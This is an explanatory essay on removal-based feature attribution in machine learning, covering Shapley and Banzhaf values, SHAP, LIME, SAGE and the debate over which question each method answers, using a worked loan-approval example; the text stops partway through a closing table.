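# Removal-Based Explanation and the Question Each Attribution Method Answers

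## How Shapley Values Score the Features of a Prediction

Removal-based explanation explains a machine learning model by working out how its output would change if some of its inputs were missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) named the approach in *Explaining by Removing*. Its best-known methods use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it.

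Here, a model is a function that takes a list of features and returns a prediction. The features might be a patient's age and blood pressure, and the prediction the probability of a disease. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it influenced the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, start with the example of a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The prior chance of survival was 32%, and their model gave her a 67% chance. In the attribution, only her sex raised the prediction. Her third-class ticket lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

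That model was naive Bayes, a simple model whose prediction splits into one term per feature after taking logarithms, so the scores can be read directly from those terms. Most models do not split this way. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so there are many ways to divide the credit, including the Shapley value.

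### A loan with three features

Suppose a loan model returns 1 (approve) if the applicant has sufficient income and offers collateral, a guarantor, or both. Otherwise it returns 0 (refuse). One applicant has all three, so the model returns 1. How much of the approval is due to each of the three?

A removal-based explanation looks at what the model would return for this applicant with some features missing. A coalition is a set of features that the method treats as present while it removes all the others. Three features give eight coalitions, from the empty one to the full one. The model still needs an input value for each removed feature. This example uses the simplest convention, which sets a removed feature to 0, meaning insufficient income, no collateral or no guarantor. Other conventions can change the scores.

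With the convention fixed, every coalition S has a value, written u(S), which is here the model's output when only the features in S are present. The function u is the value function. For the loan it looks like this:

| Features present | u(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 0 |
| Collateral | 0 |
| Guarantor | 0 |
| Income, collateral | 1 |
| Income, guarantor | 1 |
| Collateral, guarantor | 0 |
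| Income, collateral, guarantor | 1 |

A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in u when the feature joins it. Adding collateral to income alone raises u from 0 to 1, a marginal contribution of 1. Adding collateral to the guarantor alone changes nothing, because the applicant still has no income. Adding it to income and guarantor together also changes nothing, because the model already approves the loan. Collateral therefore has four marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the other two features (including the empty coalition), and a method that gives collateral a single score has to reduce them to one number.

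### The formula in words

Lloyd Shapley published his method in 1953, in a paper about games. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value for every coalition of players, the amount its members can secure by working together. The lecture slides *Shapley values* (Covert and Lee, 2022) use the example of a company, where the employees are the players and a coalition's value is the profit the company would earn with only those employees. For a prediction, the features are the players and the model's output is the value.

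Write D for the set of all features and d for their number. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and the square bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, which is the change in u when i is added to S. The two factors in front weight this contribution by the probability of drawing S in two steps. The first step draws a coalition size from 0 to d − 1, each with probability 1/d. The second draws a coalition of that size from the other features, each with equal probability. The Shapley value is the average marginal contribution of i over all such draws.

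For the loan, the possible sizes are 0, 1 and 2, and each has a chance of one third. Start with income:

- At size 0, income joins an empty coalition. The model still refuses, so the change is 0.
- At size 1, income joins either collateral or the guarantor. Both times the refusal turns into an approval, so the average change is 1.
- At size 2, income joins collateral and guarantor together, and the change is 1.

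The average of 0, 1 and 1 is 2/3, the Shapley value of income.

For collateral, the change at size 0 is 0. At size 1, the change is 1 if the coalition contains income and 0 if it contains the guarantor, which averages to 1/2. At size 2, the coalition already contains both income and the guarantor, so collateral adds 0. The average of 0, 1/2 and 0 is 1/6. The guarantor has the same role in the model as collateral, so it also gets 1/6.

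### Orders of arrival

The Shapley value can also be described in a way that many people find easier to picture. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) has the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each player's value is the expected change in u when that player arrives.

The loan has six orders of arrival, and in each of them exactly one feature turns the refusal into an approval:

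| Order of arrival | Feature whose arrival brings approval |
|---|---|
| Income, collateral, guarantor | Collateral |
| Income, guarantor, collateral | Guarantor |
| Collateral, income, guarantor | Income |
| Collateral, guarantor, income | Income |
| Guarantor, income, collateral | Income |
| Guarantor, collateral, income | Income |

Adding income produces the approval in four of the six possible orders, adding collateral in one, and adding the guarantor in one. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

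This holds in general. In a random order, feature i is equally likely to be in any of the d places, so the number of features ahead of it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to d − 1. Given that number, every set of that many other features is equally likely to be the one ahead. These are the two stages of the lottery. Counting the orders gives the same result. The features in S can come before i in |S|! orders, the remaining features can come after it in (d − 1 − |S|)! orders, and there are d! orders in total. The weight in the formula therefore equals |S|!(d − 1 − |S|)!/d!, which is the form most papers print.

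Shapley's 1967 paper contains an example with the same structure as the loan example. Some traders own a right glove and others a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. With one right glove and two left ones, each coalition of traders has the same value as in the loan table, with the right glove in place of income and the left gloves in place of collateral and guarantor. Shapley's figures are 0.667 for the owner of the right glove and 0.167 for each owner of a left one. He adds that under perfect competition the glove in oversupply would sell for nothing, whereas his value gives its owners some credit for their bargaining power. Collateral and guarantor are also in oversupply, since the applicant could lose either one and still get the loan, but each still scores 1/6.

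The order of arrival matters only because the loan's features interact. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition if removal means substituting a fixed default value. Sankaran (2026) notes in *SHAP Computation* that the Shapley value is then the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the default. Any way of averaging the contributions would give the same result. When features interact, the result depends on how much weight the average gives each contribution.

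### Not a plain average over coalitions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the Shapley value as "a weighted average of all possible differences", where each difference is the feature's contribution to one coalition. People often leave out the word "weighted", but an average that counts every coalition equally is a different quantity, the Banzhaf value, which grew out of work on voting power in the 1960s. For income in the loan example, three of the four marginal contributions are 1, so the plain average is 3/4, while the Shapley value is 2/3.

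The gap comes from how many coalitions there are of each size. In a model with ten features, the nine features other than the one being scored form 512 coalitions. Of these, 252 have four or five members, and only two are extreme (the empty coalition and the one with all nine). A plain average therefore places about half of its weight on the two middle sizes and less than half a percent on the two extremes. The Shapley value gives each size a tenth of the weight, so the two middle sizes together receive a fifth, as do the two extremes. It therefore gives far more weight to what a feature does on its own and to what it adds when all the others are present. Covert and colleagues cite a 1979 paper by Dubey and Shapley that describes the difference as one between considering all orders of the players, as the Shapley value does, and considering all subsets, as the Banzhaf value does.

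### Four properties

Shapley derived his weights from conditions that a fair division should meet, and he proved that only one formula meets them all. Modern accounts usually list four conditions.

Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the values of the full and empty coalitions. Symmetry means that two features get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. The dummy property means that a feature scores 0 if adding it never changes a coalition's value. Additivity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

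(The 1953 paper had only three axioms. As the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists them, the other two are symmetry and linearity, and a single condition does the work of both efficiency and dummy.)

The loan example illustrates most of these properties. The scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 sum to 1, which is the difference between the model's output for this applicant, who is approved, and its output for an applicant with nothing, who is refused. Collateral and guarantor are interchangeable, so they score the same. If the application form also asked for a favourite colour and the model ignored it, the colour would score 0. Illustrating additivity requires a second model. If a bank adds the outputs of two models, it can explain the total by adding the two sets of scores, provided it removes features in the same way for both.

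According to Covert and colleagues, the Banzhaf value has all of these properties except efficiency. The theorem does not establish whether an explanation of a prediction should divide a total among the features.

### How the value reached machine learning

Lipovetsky and Conklin used Shapley values in 2001 to score the features of linear regressions whose inputs overlap, retraining the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko came to Shapley values from a different problem, explaining single predictions by any classifier. The general methods available at that point hid one feature at a time to see how the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed the flaw in this with the expression 1 OR 1. If either 1 is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so hiding one input at a time wrongly makes both look irrelevant.

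They solved this by looking at every subset of the inputs, treating a hidden input as equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expression has a 3/4 chance of coming out as 1 when both inputs are hidden, and is certain to be 1 when either or both are known. The value function measures the gain over knowing nothing, so it is 1/4 for every coalition except the empty one. Each input adds 1/4 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/8, and the two scores sum to the full gain of 1/4.

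Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. In a modest example from Sankaran, explaining 100 predictions from a model with ten features, using 100 model runs to estimate the value of each coalition, takes some ten million runs, or nearly three hours at a millisecond each. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid evaluating every subset by sampling orders of arrival. Their method draws a random order, adds the feature of interest to the features that come before it, and records the change in the coalition's value. The average change over many draws is an estimate of the feature's Shapley value. A few thousand draws can replace an enumeration that would take too long to finish.

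Lundberg and Lee then made the approach popular. They described an early version of their work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), as an extension of the method of Štrumbelj and his colleagues. Their 2017 paper introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, which now covers both a family of methods and the software that computes them. The SHAP scores for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction, which serves as the starting point when no feature is known. Lundberg and Lee also proved a uniqueness theorem of their own. It shows that, for a given way of representing missing features, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable in any explanation that adds up one effect per feature.

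For the loan, the scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for collateral and guarantor. Each score is an average over partial applications that the applicant never made. Critics doubt that such an average tells anyone what they want to know about a decision. Defenders reply that it correctly answers one precise question among several. That reply leaves open who has to choose the question.

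## Three Choices That Define a Removal-Based Method

Leo Breiman introduced the permutation test in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. The test shuffles one column of a dataset and records how much worse the model then performs. Zeiler and Fergus published occlusion in 2014 for neural networks that classify images. It blanks out one patch of a picture and records how much the prediction for that picture changes. Covert and Lee's lecture slides, *Removal-based explanations* (2022), put the two methods side by side. Both methods remove the information in one feature, compare the model before and after, and use the difference as the feature's score. The methods differ in how they remove the information and in what they compare.

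*Explaining by Removing* extends this comparison to 26 published methods. Covert and colleagues specify each method by three choices. The removal rule determines how to compute a prediction when some features are absent. The model behaviour is the quantity the method measures as it removes features, such as one prediction or the error over a whole dataset. The summary rule condenses the values of all the coalitions into one score per feature or one selected set of features. The loan example so far uses zeros as its removal rule, the decision on one applicant as its model behaviour and the Shapley value as its summary rule.

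Any removal rule can go with any behaviour and any summary rule. Covert and colleagues list fourteen removal rules, six behaviours and eight summary rules, which makes 672 possible combinations, though some of the options overlap. They implemented 80 combinations, 68 of them new. Researchers still use the framework to organise the field. For example, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) cites it as showing what many attribution methods have in common.

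### The removal rule

A model f has no output for an incomplete input, so a removal rule supplies one. Here x is the full input, $x_S$ is the values of the features in coalition S, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside S. The removal rule defines a function $F(x_S)$, which returns a prediction for every coalition and may depend only on the values in $x_S$. If two applicants differ only in income, F must give them the same prediction when income is removed. Most rules also make F equal to f when all the features are present.

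*InstaSHAP* (2025) names three approaches as the most popular. Baseline removal replaces the absent features with fixed default values r:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

Marginal removal averages the model's output over values of the absent features drawn from the whole population, without regard to the present ones:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional removal averages only over values that are likely given the present features:

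$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Suppose we remove the loan applicant's income and keep collateral and guarantor. The model approves this application whenever the value filled in for income is "sufficient". If 60% of all applicants have sufficient income, and 80% of those with both collateral and a guarantor do, then the coalition of collateral and guarantor has a value of 0 under baseline removal with zeros, 0.6 under marginal removal and 0.8 under conditional removal. The full application has a value of 1 under all three rules, so removing income lowers the value by 1, 0.4 or 0.2 respectively. Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional removal is better suited to explanations.

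Conditional removal is hard because it needs a separate distribution for every coalition. Some methods approximate it with a generative model that fills in the missing part of an image. Others train a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the original model's predictions when some features are hidden. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, uses the trees themselves. When a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of the dataset that went down it.

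A more drastic option is to train a new model without the feature. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) does this for each feature in turn. Covert and colleagues include it in their framework but note that the predictions for smaller sets of features no longer come from the original model. The new model can compensate for the missing feature by relying on others that carry the same information. A low LOCO score can therefore mean that a feature is redundant in the data, even if the original model depends on it heavily.

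### The model behaviour

Once F is in place, the method needs a single number for each coalition. This is the value function u(S). The simplest choice is the prediction itself:

$$u(S) = F(x_S)$$

SHAP, LIME and occlusion all use this. Another option brings in the correct answer y, and measures how wrong each partial prediction is with a loss function ℓ:

$$u(S) = -\ell\big(F(x_S), y\big)$$

The minus sign makes higher values better, so that a feature which reduces the error gets a positive score. Averaging this quantity over all inputs and labels gives a value function for a whole dataset:

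$$u(S) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(F(X_S), Y\big)\big]$$

In the loan example, this choice can reverse the sign of every Shapley value. Suppose the bank grants the loan and the applicant defaults. Let the label be 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults, and let the loss be the squared difference between prediction and label. This applicant's label is 0, so the loss of every coalition is the square of the model's output. The output is always 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the negative loss is the old value function with its sign reversed. The Shapley values become −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6.

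The model, the applicant, the removal rule and the summary rule are unchanged. Sufficient income still contributed most to the approval, but the approval was a mistake, so income also contributed most to the error. Someone who reads the negative score as "income counted against the applicant" would conclude the opposite of what happened.

If the applicant repays, the negative loss equals the old value function minus 1. Subtracting a constant doesn't change any marginal contribution, so the scores are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

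Now suppose the dataset contains only two applicants, who submitted this same application, and one repaid while the other defaulted. With zeros still replacing absent features, every coalition has an average loss of 1/2, so all three features score 0. The model's predictions for both applicants depend on these features, but the features don't improve its accuracy. A feature can therefore strongly affect individual predictions and still get a small score when the score is based on loss over a dataset.

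A method can also measure the loss against the model's prediction from all the features instead of the true label. This shows how well a few features reproduce that prediction, whether or not it is correct. In the loan example, the scores are positive whether or not the applicant repays. Shapley Effects uses a version of this over a dataset, and with squared error it divides the variance of the model's output among the features.

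These differences arise because the explanations describe different things. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they explain the same model behaviour but differ in how they remove features or handle interactions. It excludes comparisons between local explanations, which concern one prediction, and global ones, which concern the model's behaviour over a dataset, because the two describe different aspects of a model.

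### Where the familiar methods sit

The table below includes three methods not yet introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple additive model to the results. RISE hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average prediction when that pixel is visible. SAGE applies the Shapley value to the model's performance over a dataset, which makes it a global counterpart of SHAP.

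| Method | Removal rule | Model behaviour | Summary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Baseline (zeros) | One prediction | Remove one feature |
| RISE | Baseline (zeros) | One prediction | Mean when included |
| LIME, images | Baseline (chosen defaults) | One prediction | Fitted additive model |
| LIME, tabular data | Random replacement values | One prediction | Fitted additive model |
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal | One prediction | Shapley value |
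| SAGE | Conditional | Loss over a dataset | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Loss over a dataset | Remove one feature |
| LOCO | Separately trained model | Loss over a dataset | Remove one feature |

SHAP has two removal rules because Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional removal and offered marginal removal as a practical approximation, which became the default in their software. So two people who report "SHAP values" for the same prediction may have computed different quantities.

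Several pairs of methods in the table differ in only one cell. Changing the summary rule turns occlusion into RISE, and changing the removal rule turns a permutation test into LOCO. SHAP with conditional removal becomes SAGE when the model behaviour changes from one prediction to the loss over a dataset. A feature's SAGE score is exactly the average, over the dataset, of its Shapley values for the loss on each prediction.

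### One loan, six summaries

A user cannot take in a separate value for every coalition, so the summary rule determines which information the explanation keeps. We now return to the original loan example, where absent features are set to zero and the behaviour is the decision itself. We keep this value function fixed and change only the summary rule.

The cheapest summary removes each feature from the full set and records the loss in value:

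$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Without income, the model refuses the loan, so income scores 1. Without collateral the applicant still has a guarantor, and without the guarantor still has collateral, so both score 0. The reverse procedure starts from nothing and adds a single feature:

$$a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$$

No feature secures the loan alone, so all three score 0. Each of these summaries is fast because it needs only one coalition per feature beyond the starting point, but it ignores the coalitions in between. Removing one feature at a time gives no credit to collateral or guarantor, although the applicant needs one of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out the same flaw with the example 1 OR 1.

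The Shapley and Banzhaf values use all the coalitions. The Banzhaf value is

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \big[u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

Income scores 3/4. Collateral makes a difference only when it joins income alone, which is one of four coalitions, so it scores 1/4. The guarantor also scores 1/4. The scores add up to 5/4, which is more than the total change being explained.

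RISE takes the average value of the coalitions that contain the feature:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[u(S) \mid i \in S\big]$$

If every coalition is equally likely, as in the published experiments with RISE, income scores 3/4, because the model approves three of the four applications that include it. Collateral and guarantor each score 1/2. RISE doesn't subtract the average output when the feature is missing, so its scores are average outputs rather than contributions. For example, the favourite colour, which the model ignores, scores 0 under the Shapley and Banzhaf values but would score 3/8 under RISE, the approval rate over all coalitions. RISE still ranks the features in the same order as the Banzhaf value, because with equally likely coalitions each RISE score is the overall approval rate plus half the Banzhaf value.

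Some methods return a set of features instead of scores. One version looks for the smallest coalition that reaches a given value t:

$$S^* = \arg\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(S) \ge t$$

With t = 1, the answer is income together with either collateral or the guarantor. These two sets tie, so a method that reports only one omits an equally good answer.

| Summary rule | Income | Collateral | Guarantor | Question it answers |
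|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 1 | 0 | 0 | Would the approval disappear if only this feature were missing? |
| Add one | 0 | 0 | 0 | Would this feature win approval by itself? |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How much does the feature add on average when features arrive in a random order? |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | How much does the feature add on average when a coin toss decides whether each other feature is present? |
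| Mean when included | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How often does the model approve when this feature is present and coin tosses decide the rest? |
| Smallest sufficient set | Selected | One of these two | One of these two | Which few features are enough for approval? |

A related method, Meaningful Perturbations, instead searches for a small set of features whose removal lowers the value. In the loan example, that set is income alone, so an applicant who asks what would have overturned the approval gets one feature rather than the pair that was enough to produce it.

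The Banzhaf values do not add up to 1, which counts in favour of Shapley, but merging two entries preserves their total Banzhaf value and can change their total Shapley value. Suppose the bank replaces the separate entries for collateral and guarantor with one combined entry, present only if the applicant offers both. The Banzhaf value of the combined entry is 1/2, the sum of the two old values. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the two old Shapley values sum to only 1/3, so the merger cuts the Shapley credit for income from 2/3 to 1/2. Covert and colleagues regard the Shapley value as the most complete summary, but they allow that the choice between these two properties may depend on the use.

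### Interactions and who gets the credit

The scores in the table diverge because the features of the loan work only in combination. Let I, C and G equal 1 when income, collateral and guarantor are present and 0 when they are absent. The value function is then

$$u = IC + IG - ICG$$

Income and collateral together are worth 1, and so are income and the guarantor. The last term corrects for counting the approval twice when all three are present. Every term contains at least two features, so adding one feature to nothing always gives 0.

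Each scoring rule divides these terms among the features differently. Scoring a feature by adding it alone gives it no share of any interaction. Scoring a feature by removing it gives it the full value of every interaction it belongs to, so income gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and collateral gets 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its features, so income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and collateral gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The Banzhaf value gives each feature half of a two-way interaction and a quarter of a three-way one, so income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

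Herbinger and colleagues call the result of adding one feature its "pure" effect, its Shapley value the "partial" effect, and the result of removing it the "full" effect, according to how much of the interactions each includes. They prove that, with the removal rule and the model behaviour held fixed, any two of these scores differ by a weighted sum of the interactions that involve the feature, so the scores are equal when there are no such interactions.

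Their example is a model that computes $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Under marginal removal, the pure effect of $X_1$ is zero, because its positive and negative influences cancel when $X_2$ is unknown. Its full effect is $3x_1x_2$, which can be large. The disagreement disappears if the analysis covers only cases with $X_2 = 1$, where both scores are $3x_1$. Herbinger and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches for such regions of the data. Explaining a narrower set of cases reduces the number of competing answers, and the user receives several regional explanations instead of a single global one.

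### What LIME's weights decide

LIME appears to work differently from all of these. It averages no marginal contributions, but fits an additive model to the value function. The additive model g starts from a constant $b_0$ and adds a fixed amount $b_i$ for every feature present, so its value for coalition S is $g(S) = b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i$. LIME chooses these numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\big[u(S) - g(S)\big]^2 + \Omega$$

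The fitted amounts $b_i$ are the scores. The weight π(S) sets how much an error on coalition S matters. The penalty Ω usually pushes small scores to zero, so that the explanation includes fewer features.

Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty, this procedure can yield four of the summary rules above through the choice of weights alone. Two of these cases rest on earlier results, by Hammer and Holzman for the Banzhaf value and by Charnes and colleagues for the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee rediscovered the Shapley result for SHAP.

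| Weight on coalition S | Scores that result | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at most one feature is absent, otherwise 0 | Remove one | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 if at most one feature is present, otherwise 0 | Add one | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 for every coalition | Banzhaf value | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| $\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{\lvert S\rvert}\,\lvert S\rvert\,(d-\lvert S\rvert)}$ | Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

In the remove-one and add-one cases, only d + 1 coalitions have nonzero weight, and the additive model has d + 1 parameters, so it fits those coalitions exactly. For the loan with at most one feature absent, the fitted model has a constant of 0 and an effect of 1 for income. It reproduces the approval of the full application, the two approvals with one form of security missing, and the refusal without income.

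With equal weights on all eight coalitions, no additive model fits perfectly. The best one has a constant of −1/4 and effects of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. It correctly predicts 1 for the full application, but it predicts −1/4 for the empty application, whose true value is 0. The Banzhaf total is therefore 5/4, the difference between these two predictions, rather than 1.

The Shapley weights are infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must be exact at those two points, and the scores must add up to the difference between the two coalitions' values. With three features, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, so the Banzhaf and Shapley scores for the loan differ only because the Shapley fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. With more features, the weights also vary with coalition size. With ten features, for example, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight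 of a coalition of five.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, estimates Shapley values by fitting this regression to a sample of coalitions.

LIME lets the user set the weights and the penalty, and for most settings the scores match none of the four rules, so the result does not make LIME's scores Shapley values in general. With arbitrary weights, the scores can also lose basic properties, such as giving zero to a feature that never changes any coalition's value. Even a user who keeps LIME's default settings has chosen how to weigh coalitions, and therefore which question the scores answer.

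### How much the choices matter on real data

The loan is an extreme case because every feature in it depends on another. To see how much the choices matter on real data, Covert and colleagues applied 30 combinations of them to a model that uses twelve features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared the resulting explanations for 256 people.

Many of the explanations were similar. Shapley values were close to Banzhaf values, and fairly close to the scores from removing or adding one feature. RISE's mean when included differed greatly from the rest, as expected, because it does not measure a contribution. Among the removal rules, fixed default values and uniformly random values gave very different results from the others. Drawing the absent features jointly from the data gave almost the same results as drawing each one separately. Covert and colleagues infer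 from this that the features in this dataset are only weakly related, or that the model does not capture the relations.

The same comparison on images of handwritten digits produced much larger differences. One example explained the model's loss on an image of a four. The gap at the top of a four matters because it distinguishes the digit from a nine. When removed pixels are set to zero, the blank pixels in that gap score 0 under every summary rule built on marginal contributions, because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. A surrogate model avoids this problem. But when Covert and colleagues combined the surrogate with removing one pixel at a time, the loss barely changed, probably because neighbouring pixels reveal the missing one, and the result was mostly noise. Combining the surrogate with the Shapley value did highlight the gap.

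Although this is a visual judgement about a single image, it qualifies the claim that the three choices are independent. A user can combine them freely, but a summary rule that works well with one removal rule may be useless with another.

### What falls outside the framework

Many explanation methods for neural networks compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes by a tiny amount, or pass scores backwards through the network by some other rule, without removing anything. Covert and Lee (2022) point out in *Propagation-based explanations* that a gradient measures sensitivity, which may not indicate the effect of removal. Suppose the loan model received income as an amount, and the applicant earned far more than the threshold. A small change in income would not change the decision, so the gradient would be zero, but removing income would still turn the approval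 into a refusal.

The boundary is not completely sharp. Multiplying the gradient by the input value approximates the effect of setting the input to zero, which is what occlusion measures. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for images, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

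This corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for continuous quantities. If the formula IC + IG − ICG also defined the loan model for inputs between 0 and 1, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would give 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the Shapley value. But another smooth function could match the loan table at every coalition and take different values in between, in which case Integrated Gradients could give different scores while the Shapley values stayed the same.

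Other frameworks cover different sets of methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents one by Han and colleagues, which treats an explanation as a simple model that approximates the original near one input. It covers occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME and several gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients. All eight of its methods explain single predictions, however, so it excludes permutation tests and SAGE. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), the source of Herbinger and colleagues' three kinds of effect, covers both gradient-based and global methods.

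Two of the removal rules that Covert and colleagues list also violate their definition, which requires that a prediction not depend on the values of absent features. One is blurring, which Meaningful Perturbations uses. A blurred image still contains traces of the original, and large shapes such as mountains remain recognisable.

The other is LIME's rule for tabular data, which replaces a removed category with a randomly chosen different one. Each of the loan's features has only two values, so removing a feature flips it. Suppose two applicants both offer collateral and a guarantor, but only the first has sufficient income. When LIME removes income, it gives the first applicant insufficient income and the second sufficient income. The model then refuses the first and approves the second, although their applications differ only in the feature that is supposedly absent.

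## The Defence That Each Method Answers Its Own Question

The loan model made one decision about one applicant, and six summary rules described that decision in six different ways. It is tempting to conclude that at most one of them is right. The pluralist defence rejects this conclusion. It holds that attribution methods answer different legitimate questions, so each should be judged by its own. The argument runs as follows:

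1. Once someone has fixed the removal rule, the model behaviour and the summary rule, every score is a precisely defined quantity.
2. A different choice on any of these three points generally defines a different quantity, which answers a different question.
3. A correct answer to one question can be a wrong answer to another without ceasing to be correct.
4. A method is therefore at fault only when someone uses it for a question that it does not answer.

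The mean and median household incomes of a town usually differ, but this doesn't mean that one of them is wrong. The median is useful for knowing what a typical household earns, and the mean for working out the town's total income. Similarly, a critic who finds an odd-looking attribution score still has to show that people rely on it for the wrong purpose.

The conclusion should also allow that a method can be at fault for estimating its own quantity badly. The first premise concerns the quantity itself, but software often returns only an estimate of it. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) review 24 algorithms for Shapley scores and warn that estimates based on conditional removal are generally biased, and that the error is hard to measure because nobody knows the true conditional averages.

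### Who makes the argument

The argument combines claims from several papers. Covert and colleagues supply the framework behind the first two premises, and they write that each value function "serves a distinct purpose". However, they wrote *Explaining by Removing* to organise a scattered literature, not to rebut anyone. The paper mentions the best-known critique of Shapley explanations, by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, only twice and in passing, once on the psychology behind SHAP and once on how correlated features share credit.

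Chen and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *Explaining by Removing*, reply to one of Kumar and colleagues' criticisms, that there are two popular kinds of Shapley explanation, one with marginal and one with conditional removal. The reply has two parts. The first is that many other explanation methods face the same choice, as does anyone who studies correlated features. In a linear regression with correlated inputs, for example, different sets of coefficients can be equally accurate. This part is weak, because showing that other methods share a problem does not solve it.

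The second part, the pluralist one, gives each kind of score its own use. Marginal removal describes the function the model computes, which helps a developer debug the model. Conditional removal shows which features carry information about the model's output, which helps an auditor who suspects that the model relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it.

One of their examples is a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still give body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with influential features such as arm circumference and blood pressure. The score would mislead a developer who wants to know which features the model uses, but it is informative for someone who wants to know how much a person's body mass index reveals about the model's prediction.

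Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat the same behaviour as a defect. If a fairness review requires a model to ignore a feature, and the model does ignore it, a large conditional score could lead reviewers to think the model uses it. They list nine ways of applying the Shapley value to models, and set aside two that address a different problem, measuring importance across the whole training set. The other seven, they say, all address the same problem of attributing a single prediction, yet give very different results. They argue that this makes it meaningless to justify a method by the uniqueness of the Shapley value. They instead recommend one version, which uses baseline removal and has its own uniqueness proof.

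Sundararajan and Najmi accept that some methods answer different questions, but they disagree with the pluralists about what counts as a different question. They think "How much did this feature contribute to this prediction?" is a single question that should have a single answer. Pluralists think it is too vague to answer until someone specifies what the prediction would have been without the feature.

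Some researchers also defend pluralism about the summary rule. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) objects that influential work seems to assume only one true feature-based explanation for each prediction. It compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of features that are enough to produce the prediction, and calls them "two equally valid perspectives". Shapley values describe average importance over many altered versions of an input, whereas a minimal sufficient subset identifies the features the model used for that input alone. More recently, Herbinger and colleagues adopted part of this view in *GRANITE*, where explanations of different model behaviours do not count as disagreeing.

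### From a question to a method

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter version of their framework, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) say they want to help users reason about which tools to use. If the pluralist defence is right, a user should be able to translate a question into the three choices and arrive at a method. The table below does this for six questions a bank might ask. It includes two methods not yet discussed. LossSHAP applies the Shapley value to the loss on a single prediction. L2X, short for Learning to Explain, selects a fixed number of features that together come close to reproducing the model's output.

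| The bank's question | Removal rule | Model behaviour | Summary rule | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did each entry on this form contribute to the score the model computed? | Marginal | One prediction | Shapley value | KernelSHAP |
| How much does each entry reveal about the model's score, directly or through related entries? | Conditional | One prediction | Shapley value | SHAP with conditional removal |
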